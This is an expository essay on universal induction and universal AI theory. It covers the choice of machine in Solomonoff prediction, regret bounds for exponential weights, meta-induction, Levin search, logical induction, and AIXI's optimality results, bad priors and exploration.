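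Suppose the data follow z. After the first ten bits, the predictor based on V gives each next bit a probability above 99.9 per cent, while the predictor based on U never gives it more than 50 per cent. This disagreement lasts for nearly a million steps. V's predictor has a total loss of at most one bit, and U's has a total loss of at least a million. This is consistent with the theorem, because an interpreter that makes U behave like V has to contain z, so c is at least 999,999. A longer z would make the disagreement last longer.

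The effect of the choice of machine again depends on the order of the quantifiers. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the difference between the data's complexity per symbol on the two machines goes to zero. But Sterkenburg notes that if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. For example, a record of a million coin flips has a complexity of one bit on a machine that prints that record when given a single 0.

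This is a version of a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about later ones. The first seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But in a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" mentions the date instead. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) similarly distinguishes between "natural" machines, on which endless 0s have a shorter program than ten 0s followed by 1s, and "gruesome" machines, on which the reverse is true.

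### Looking for a natural machine

A principled way to exclude gruesome machines would solve the problem. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) ranks the search for natural universal machines first in difficulty and second in importance among the open problems he lists. A modest strategy is to list several properties that a good machine should have and prove that at least one machine has them all. A more ambitious one is to look for a single best machine. Rathmanner and Hutter also considered whether some machines are more natural than others, but Neth describes their discussion as inconclusive.

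Ordinary programming languages are an obvious first choice of machine. This choice excludes machines like V in practice, because nobody designs a language with a million arbitrary bits built in. But it does not explain why the concepts people find convenient should be a good guide to the data, which is the question the Solomonoff prior was meant to answer. Sterkenburg makes the related point that the convergence theorem supports every universal machine equally, so an argument for one of them must come from elsewhere and will closely resemble an argument for a particular inductive bias.

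### Neth's dilemma

Many defenders think that no such argument is necessary. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they give zero probability to the same events. Once we rescale the priors into proper probability distributions, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their forecasts converge with probability 1, though they can still disagree forever on some exceptional sequences. On data from a computable source, the predictors based on U and V will almost certainly come to agree, but they may disagree for a million steps first.

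Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, and also accepts that an ideal nobody can compute may be worth approximating. But the approximations need not converge with one another. A usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, so by Putnam's argument it gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability. The two then differ on which sequences are possible, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies.

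Two forecasters can see the same evidence and still end up with a disagreement that approaches the maximum. Suppose one treats the bits as fair coin flips, while the other gives half its weight to the coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. If the data are all 0s, the second forecaster becomes almost certain that the 0s will never end, while the first continues to give this a probability of zero. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If one forecaster gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the two of them becoming polarised in this way.

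So a defender can't have both computable approximations and a guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same events would restore convergence. But then they would all rule out some computable sequence from the start, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable.

A referee suggested to Neth that an agent could avoid the problem by adopting the uncomputable prior as its real opinion and treating the approximations as tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since anything it represents or acts on is presumably computable. Whether it can depends on what it takes to have a prior, which Neth leaves open.

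The dilemma is real, but it concerns what can be guaranteed. If both approximations include the true source among their hypotheses, both converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. Two mixtures that each include all sequences computable within a generous time limit will agree on all those sequences, whatever their starting machines. They can differ forever only on data that at least one of them in effect excludes. Neth adds that this should not worry subjective Bayesians, who never expected people with different priors to agree without shared assumptions.

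### The gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method, despite being incomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Hutter and others have taken the same view. On this view, we approximate the ideal by limiting the number and running time of the programs we consider, and the approximation approaches the ideal as we raise the limits. Progress in machine learning could then be a matter of getting closer to the ideal with more computing power.

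Sterkenburg replied in 2026 that this description fits every possible history of the field. For any computable prediction method, even a bad one such as "opposite of yesterday", we can define a universal machine on which a search reaches only that method within some finite limit. The method then approximates Solomonoff induction on that machine. If every computable method approximates the ideal, calling a method an approximation gives no information about how good it is.

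The advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity has the same problem. If a predictor assigns a sequence probability p, a corresponding code describes the sequence in about −log₂ p bits. Every predictor therefore favours sequences that are short in some code, so the advice excludes no predictor until we specify which codes are acceptable. Sterkenburg concludes that the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Approximations also lose the property that made the ideal attractive, which is its reliability on every computable sequence.

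This reply succeeds against anyone who leaves the choice of machine open. It is weaker against someone who fixes a machine in advance, because a method can then be a poor approximation, and raising the time limit allows more sequences to be predicted. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a particular machine, but these would have to provide the justification that the gold standard was supposed to provide. Even with a fixed machine, a higher limit gives a better predictor but never a best one, as Belot's theorem implies. A computable learner can instead compete with a class of rivals that is limited in advance.

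## Computable learners that match a limited class of rivals

The simplest limited class is a finite list of forecasters, which learning theorists call experts. An expert can be a person, a program or a scientific theory. In each round the learner receives every expert's forecast, makes its own, and then receives the outcome. The goal is a total loss close to that of the best expert, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

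*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) begins with an easy case, in which one of 100 experts never makes a mistake on a series of yes-or-no questions, but the learner doesn't know which one. If the learner follows the majority of the experts who have not yet made a mistake, each of its own mistakes eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most six mistakes, however long the series. If every expert is sometimes wrong, this method eventually eliminates them all, so it is safer to give an expert's vote less weight after a mistake than to remove the expert.

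### Exponential weights

The exponential-weights algorithm gives each expert a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a positive number that sets how fast the learner reacts. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. If η is 0.06, an expert whose total loss is 100 higher than another's has about 1/400 of the other's weight.

The guarantee requires losses between 0 and 1, and a loss function for which an average of forecasts never does worse than the average of their losses. The distance between a forecast and the outcome is one such function. With N experts and T rounds, the learner's regret relative to the best expert is then at most

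(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this bound equal to √((T/2) ln N). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061 and the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. With a million experts and the same number of rounds, the bound rises only to about 263.

To prove the bound, we track the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. After T rounds W is at least e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best expert, because W includes that expert's weight. In each round ln W falls by at least η times the learner's loss, less η²/8. If the learner's total loss is L, it follows that

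−ηL\* ≤ ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + Tη²/8,

and rearranging gives the bound on L − L\*.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips and the 100 experts guess at random. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner has an expected loss of 5,000, but the luckiest expert will have a loss of about 4,875, so every learner has an expected regret of about 125. Regret can be much smaller under log loss, where exponential weights with η = 1 is a Bayesian mixture whose regret stays below a constant.

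The best choice of η depends on T, which may be unknown. One remedy is to restart the algorithm in periods that double in length, but this makes the bound about 3.4 times larger. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, shows that gradually reducing η gives a smaller bound of √(T ln N), or about 215 in the example. The bound can be smaller still if the best expert's total loss is known in advance to be small. For a total loss of 50, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound is about 26.

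### Every sequence, including hostile ones

The bound contains no probabilities, so it holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the outcomes and the experts' advice. Simpler methods lack this guarantee. Suppose there are two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner copies whichever has done better so far, choosing "always 0" when they are tied. On the sequence 101010… the learner is wrong in every round, while each expert is wrong in half of them. Over 10,000 rounds of this sequence, exponential weights has a loss of at most 5,059.

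That is still a very poor result for a sequence that the rule "opposite of yesterday" predicts with at most one mistake. The learner is optimal relative to its experts but not reliable, because both experts predict this sequence badly.

Averaging is also essential, because if the learner must answer 0 or 1, an opponent who can predict its answer can make it wrong every time. The usual solution is to choose the answer at random, using the weights as probabilities. The same bound then applies to the expected loss, provided the outcomes do not depend on the learner's random choices.

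Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of N, a learner can compete with a very long list of rivals. Suppose the experts are all programs of at most 20 bits, with a time limit on each forecast. There are about two million such programs, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 270. Raising the maximum length to 100 bits increases the regret bound to only about 592, but the learner would have to run more than 10³⁰ programs.

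This learner is computable, so Putnam's recipe produces a sequence on which it loses at least 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. Its regret against each 20-bit program is at most 270, so each of those programs must lose at least 4,730 on that sequence. Putnam's argument rules out a computable learner that matches every computable rival, but not one that matches a limited class of rivals by using more resources than they do.

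### Meta-induction and Hume's problem

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) argues that guarantees like this one solve Hume's problem of induction. Schurz calls his approach meta-induction because it applies induction to the track records of prediction methods instead of to events. His argument starts from the theorem that, in the long run, a version of exponential weights does at least as well as every method whose predictions and record we can access. The theorem assumes nothing about the future, so the argument is not circular. He then adds an empirical premise, that scientific methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, and concludes that meta-induction favours them now.

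Reichenbach's earlier attempt failed because nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would predict better than ordinary induction. Schurz replies that a meta-inductivist with access to a successful clairvoyant would start to follow them. His theorem allows new methods to join the pool over time, as long as their number grows more slowly than exponentially. He accepts that meta-induction may only be "the best of a bad lot" and that it needs competent methods to choose from.

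Wolpert objects that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to meta-induction as well. Any rule for combining experts is a learning algorithm, so its expected error in the next round is 1/2 if we average over all possible sequences, or over all priors. He accepts the regret bounds but classifies them as "head-to-head" results, which compare two methods on the same sequence. In his view, such comparisons are irrelevant to choosing a method under standard Bayesian decision theory. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so the bounds have little bearing on actual science.

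The two kinds of result are compatible. For example, "always 1" and exponential weights over "always 0" and "always 1" both have an average loss of 5,000 over all sequences of 10,000 bits. On the sequence of all 0s, "always 1" loses 10,000 and exponential weights loses at most 59. "Always 1" is never ahead by more than 59 on any sequence, but the averages are equal because it is slightly ahead on a great many sequences where 0s and 1s are nearly balanced.

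In his reply, *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) argues that averaging over all priors brings back the uniform prior at a higher level. He points out that the uniform prior assigns zero probability to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods. For shorter periods, he defends meta-induction as a way to achieve high success in regular environments and avoid heavy losses elsewhere, though it incurs a small regret.

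Wolpert also points out that under some priors, cross-validation does worse than a coin toss while anti-cross-validation does better, so a method like cross-validation does not always succeed when some other method does. Schurz answers that his theorem covers only accessible methods, and that a meta-inductivist with access to anti-cross-validation would learn to follow it in such a world.

Schurz is right that the bound needs no prior, and that a forecaster could reasonably want things other than low average regret. But Hume asked what reason we have to expect methods that worked in the past to keep working. The theorem gives no such reason, since it also holds in worlds where every method in the pool is about to fail. It supports a policy for using the methods we have, which is less than most people would expect from a solution to Hume's problem.

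### Levin's universal search

Learners can also compete on running time. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, does this for problems where we can quickly check a proposed solution but may not know how to find one. Examples are factoring a number and colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

The method runs all programs in parallel and checks everything they output, stopping at the first correct solution. A program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, which is also its weight in Solomonoff induction. So if some ℓ-bit program would find and check a solution in t steps, the search needs at most about 2^ℓ × t steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simpler schedule. The first program on a list runs every second step, the second runs every second remaining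 step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem. If an unknown 50-bit program can colour any colourable network of n points in n² steps, the search also takes time proportional to n². The search can match every program in this sense because it can check whether a proposed solution is correct. A forecaster cannot check its predictions this way, because it must predict before the outcome is known.

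The constant is enormous because each additional bit in the best program doubles it. If that program takes a microsecond and is 100 bits long, which is shorter than nearly all useful programs, the guaranteed time limit is about 40 quadrillion years.

Hutter points out that the search is also unsuitable for problems where checking is slow, such as multiplying large matrices. His own algorithm covers all well-defined problems by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. Its running time is at most five times the best provable time limit, plus an overhead that includes the time to find the proof. He estimates that finding a proof of 1,000 bits would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

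Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that such constants have to be huge. He notes that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove difficult theorems, so they probably have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. The search would be much faster in a programming language that wasted very few bits, and he suspects that the brain has something like one built in. As evidence, he mentions that people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. He admits that this is "just a feeling". People may instead succeed through more specialised biases and methods they learn from one another.

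Levin makes the question precise by asking whether every algorithm for a problem like three-colouring can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases. This is still open. If the answer is no, some algorithm is already close to perfect, and its constant is small.

### Logical induction

Universal search is useful when we can check an answer, whereas logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has checked them. Ordinary probability theory can't express uncertainty about an unproved theorem, because its rules require every theorem to have a probability of 1. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π.

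*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Each day a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list, the market sets prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses on each day are those under every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the list so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Its possible losses stop growing once the theorem is on the list, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently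 computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows at most polynomially with n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some program computes such a market. Each day, the program merges more traders from a list of all efficient traders into one combined trader, then looks for prices at which the combined trader has essentially nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the definition requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between.

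Continuity also handles the market's version of Putnam's bad sequence, in which each day has a statement that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader that bought these statements below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or above would always profit, but its orders would jump at 50 cents, so the definition excludes it. Over time, the inductor's price for each day's statement approaches 50 cents. The inductor learns only later which statements are true, but no permitted trader can exploit the delay. Logical inductors are thus optimal relative to a class of rivals, and the program that computes one may use far more time than any rival.

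This single criterion has many consequences. The price of each statement converges, to 1 for every theorem and to 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they dominate the Solomonoff prior. (This doesn't make the Solomonoff prior computable, because the program only approaches the limiting prices and never reaches them.)

An inductor can also recognise patterns long before proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the statement that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program for a very long time. The inductor's price for the nth statement on day n still tends to $1. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying these statements for less than $1 and profit when the proofs arrived.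 Similarly, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

Even with unlimited time, no computable method can both have probabilities that are coherent in the limit and become certain of every general statement whose instances are all true. An inductor may therefore come to trust each new instance of a pattern without ever becoming certain that the pattern always holds.

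The guarantees also give no useful limit on how long learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, there is some day, however late, from which its price for the nth statement on day n is always within that margin. They acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

A faster algorithm alone would not fix this, because the criterion does not constrain prices over any finite period. If we replaced an inductor's prices on the first 10¹⁰⁰ days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, since a trader can gain only a finite amount in finitely many days. We therefore cannot infer anything about a market's prices on a particular day from the fact that it meets the criterion.

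## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from forecasting, which usually has no effect on the data, to agents, whose actions can change everything they observe afterwards. It uses a mixture over programs to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues place this kind of agent at the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence.

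### AIXI's rule

The agent and its environment take turns. In step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a rule for the next action that we can write as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Each maximum or sum ranges over the quantity in round brackets after it, and m is the last step whose reward counts toward the agent's total.

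The final factor, the mixture ξ, is the probability that a random program prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ, so a program of ℓ bits again has weight 2^(−ℓ). The program must print each percept before it reads the next action. The agent learns from experience because programs that fail to reproduce the history so far add nothing to ξ.

The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning. The agent averages over percepts, which it can't control, and maximises over its own actions. Each later maximum comes after a sum because the agent sees that percept before choosing its next action. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, planning ten steps ahead means considering about a million futures.

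Many papers use discounting instead of a fixed last step. A reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number below 1. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight.

For example, an agent can press button A, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or button B, which gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and γ is 0.9. Pressing A forever is worth 0.5. If the agent assigns a weight of 20 per cent to the hypothesis that B gives 1, trying B is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, because the agent can go back to A after one wasted step. It therefore tries B. If the weight is 5 per cent, trying B is worth only 0.48, so the agent presses A. Pressing A gives it no information about B, so the weight stays at 5 per cent and the agent never tries B, even if B would always have given twice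 the reward.

AIXI is not computable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, competes with all agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per action. AIXItl itself needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, which is more than 10³⁰ × t for 100-bit programs. Much cruder approximations can run on real computers. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without access to the rules.

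### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. They avoid discounting by considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

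A toy version has three environments and two agents. Two of the environments each have two buttons, and pressing the correct one gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. In the third, the agent gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess. The program lengths are invented, and a real program for chess would be much longer.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Reward of chess specialist | Reward of simple learner |
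|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.375** |

The simple learner presses left first and switches if nothing happens, so it loses half the reward when the right button is the rewarded one. The specialist ignores the buttons. Legg and Hutter informally make the same comparison between IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, and conclude that the simple agent is more intelligent by their measure.

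The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment can require a very long program and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

No agent scores higher than AIXI if the score uses the same machine, environments and treatment of future rewards as AIXI, because AIXI is defined to maximise that score. The score is a weighted average over environments, so AIXI can still do badly in particular ones. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player will say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round thirteen, so a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive when the intelligent one doesn't.

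Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a computable agent can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. A lookup table containing AIXI's first k actions does this if k is large enough, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

### Irreversible choices

In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal" in a stronger sense, but he also gave an example that limits what any agent can achieve. The example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent's first action alone determines its reward at every step. In one environment, starting with action 0 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and starting with action 1 gives a reward of 0. In the other environment, these rewards are swapped.

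A deterministic agent has no information before its first action, so it takes the same first action in both environments and gets nothing in one of them. An agent that chooses by coin toss has an expected reward of only half the maximum in each. If the two environments have equal weights, every agent has the same average reward, so an agent can maximise the average and still get nothing in one environment.

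Both environments have very short programs. A predictor makes at most about K errors on a source with a K-bit program, but here the agent loses all its future rewards after one error. No bound that depends only on the environment's complexity can rule this out.

Even when mistakes are reversible, learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. Suppose one of 2²⁰ actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A predictor sees the right answer after each guess, so it can make at most about 20 errors on a 20-bit source. A failed action rules out only that action, so for any fixed order of trying the actions, there is an environment in which the agent fails 1,048,575 times before it succeeds. Hutter concludes that the best general bound on errors is on the order of 2^K.

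Hutter did find a conditional guarantee. If some single policy eventually earns nearly the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then a Bayesian agent with a mixture over that class will also do so as its lifetime grows. Slot machines with unknown odds form such a class, as do repeated games and prediction problems. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, because it contains Hutter's irreversible pair.

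### Success in the long run

A more forgiving standard compares the agent's performance only with what it can still achieve from its current position. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best still available tends to zero. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

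An agent that has ruined its prospects counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that point. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In one environment, pushing a lever up gives a reward of 1/2 and pulling it down gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pulling down 28 times in a row loses about a quarter of the discounted future reward, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely many times. A second environment is identical until the agent's last run of 28 downward pulls has ended. After that, another 28 downward pulls in a row would make every further pull give a reward of 1. Pulling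 down from then on has a value of about 0.75, but the agent never again pulls down 28 times in a row, so it gets at most 0.5.

The argument fails for agents that randomise. Such an agent can pull the lever down at each step with a small probability that shrinks so slowly that runs of 28 pulls keep occurring. The expected loss from exploring is then small at any moment, but the agent will eventually find the hidden reward. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. It explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

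Some deterministic agents with geometric discounting are weakly optimal, but no computable ones are. For any computable deterministic agent, there is a computable environment that computes the agent's next action and rewards only a different one, much like Putnam's bad sequence. Weak optimality also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. A worthwhile experiment may then have to last as long as the agent has already run, and Lattimore and Hutter show that with these weights no deterministic agent, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

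Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments. The agent with two buttons shows how this can happen. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) notes that Bayesian agents can fail even on a finite list of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

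### Bad universal priors

A bad choice of universal machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, because the predictor eventually corrects for it as it sees more data. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For nearly any behaviour, they can construct a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to that behaviour.

Take a computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates. Then mix the two as

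ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment has a positive weight in it.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights never change. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps 99 per cent of the weight. Deviating gives no reward under ν, so its expected value is at most 0.0099 overall. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because it would have to deviate to find out. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

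With such a prior, AIXI might predict only every third bit correctly in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is an exception, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

Unlike the machine with a million arbitrary bits built in, the dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, it can imitate the original machine with a prefix of about seven bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the original machine needs a prefix with little more than descriptions of itself and of π. If π is simple, a rule against unnatural machines that admits only those with short translations in both directions would not exclude the dogmatic one.

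*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl from acting. Another construction, for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, has the machine use the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so that every policy has the same expected reward in the mixture. This machine is unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits.

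These results also undermine two optimality claims for AIXI. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that behaves differently, some environment gives the policy high rewards and the rival low rewards forever after their actions first differ.

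The other claim, that AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score, is true only when the score uses the same machine as AIXI. In the toy example, if chess had a 1-bit program and each button environment had a 3-bit program, the specialist would score 0.5 and the simple learner 0.19. In general, we can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the reward is always 0 after AIXI's first action and always 1 after any other first action. AIXI then scores close to 0 and the best agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter similarly show that we can bring the score of any computable policy, including "do nothing", as close as we like to the highest score by choosing the machine.

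Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI might still do well with a prior based on an ordinary programming language, since the theorems show only that bad machines exist. But a defender of AIXI needs an argument for a particular machine much more than a defender of Solomonoff prediction does. Orseau's result also shows that, even with a good machine, AIXI explores too little in some environments.

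### Agents that explore more

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which leads a Bayesian agent to start collecting rewards before it has learned much. They note, however, that if the agent can always get back to any situation and its horizon grows without limit, it is strongly asymptotically optimal, because experiments never do permanent harm and are always worthwhile eventually.

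In other classes we can change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp follows the Bayesian policy but adds periods of exploration when it expects to learn enough from them. It is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine. This optimality requires it to sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent acts as if the most rewarding environment that fits the data were the true one, so with the two buttons it would try B at once. They prove that, for any finite class of deterministic environments, the agent eventually acts optimally and makes only a bounded number of errors.

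Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, picks one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. With a 5 per cent weight on the hypothesis that B yields reward, it would try B after about twenty picks on average. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best value still available tends to zero in every computable environment. None of these remedies helps with irreversible choices, and more exploration makes fatal choices more likely.

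The agents above all predict how the environment will respond and then plan. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that neither a model of the environment nor planning is necessary. Their agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture to predict, for each available action, the discounted reward it will receive over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

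The agent learns its total reward over H steps only after those steps have passed. AIQI therefore inserts past totals into its record at intervals of at least H steps, so that every total it uses is already complete.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best value still available eventually stays below any chosen ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their conditions are met if the agent looks 917 steps ahead, rounds rewards to 10,000 levels, and acts at random once in 10,000 steps. But reaching that point can take a very long time. If only random actions could produce the 28 downward pulls in the lever example, the expected wait would be more than 10¹²⁰ steps.

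AIQI and AIXI also learn different things from another agent's behaviour. AIQI learns how well each action turned out for that agent, which may have chosen badly afterwards. AIXI learns how the environment works, so it can plan a better course of action.

The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its hypotheses. This circularity is one case of a more general problem.

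### Agents outside their own hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and is not part of it. A real agent is part of the world it must predict. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that programs can generate or at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. So if the environment contains AIXI or another agent like it, the true environment may not be among AIXI's hypotheses, in which case the guarantees that rest on dominance no longer apply.

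Time limits on the hypotheses don't solve this. An agent that considers every program with a given time limit needs more time than that limit, so it still can't be one of its own hypotheses.

A direct approach is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next percept, even in an environment that simply repeats each action back to the agent. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they sum to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments, but it is not known whether this works in random ones. It is also not known whether the agent would ever choose the sequences that cause the problem.

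Game theorists met a similar difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players of a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each gives positive weight to the others' actual strategies. This grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. For example, if two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither finishes.

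### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

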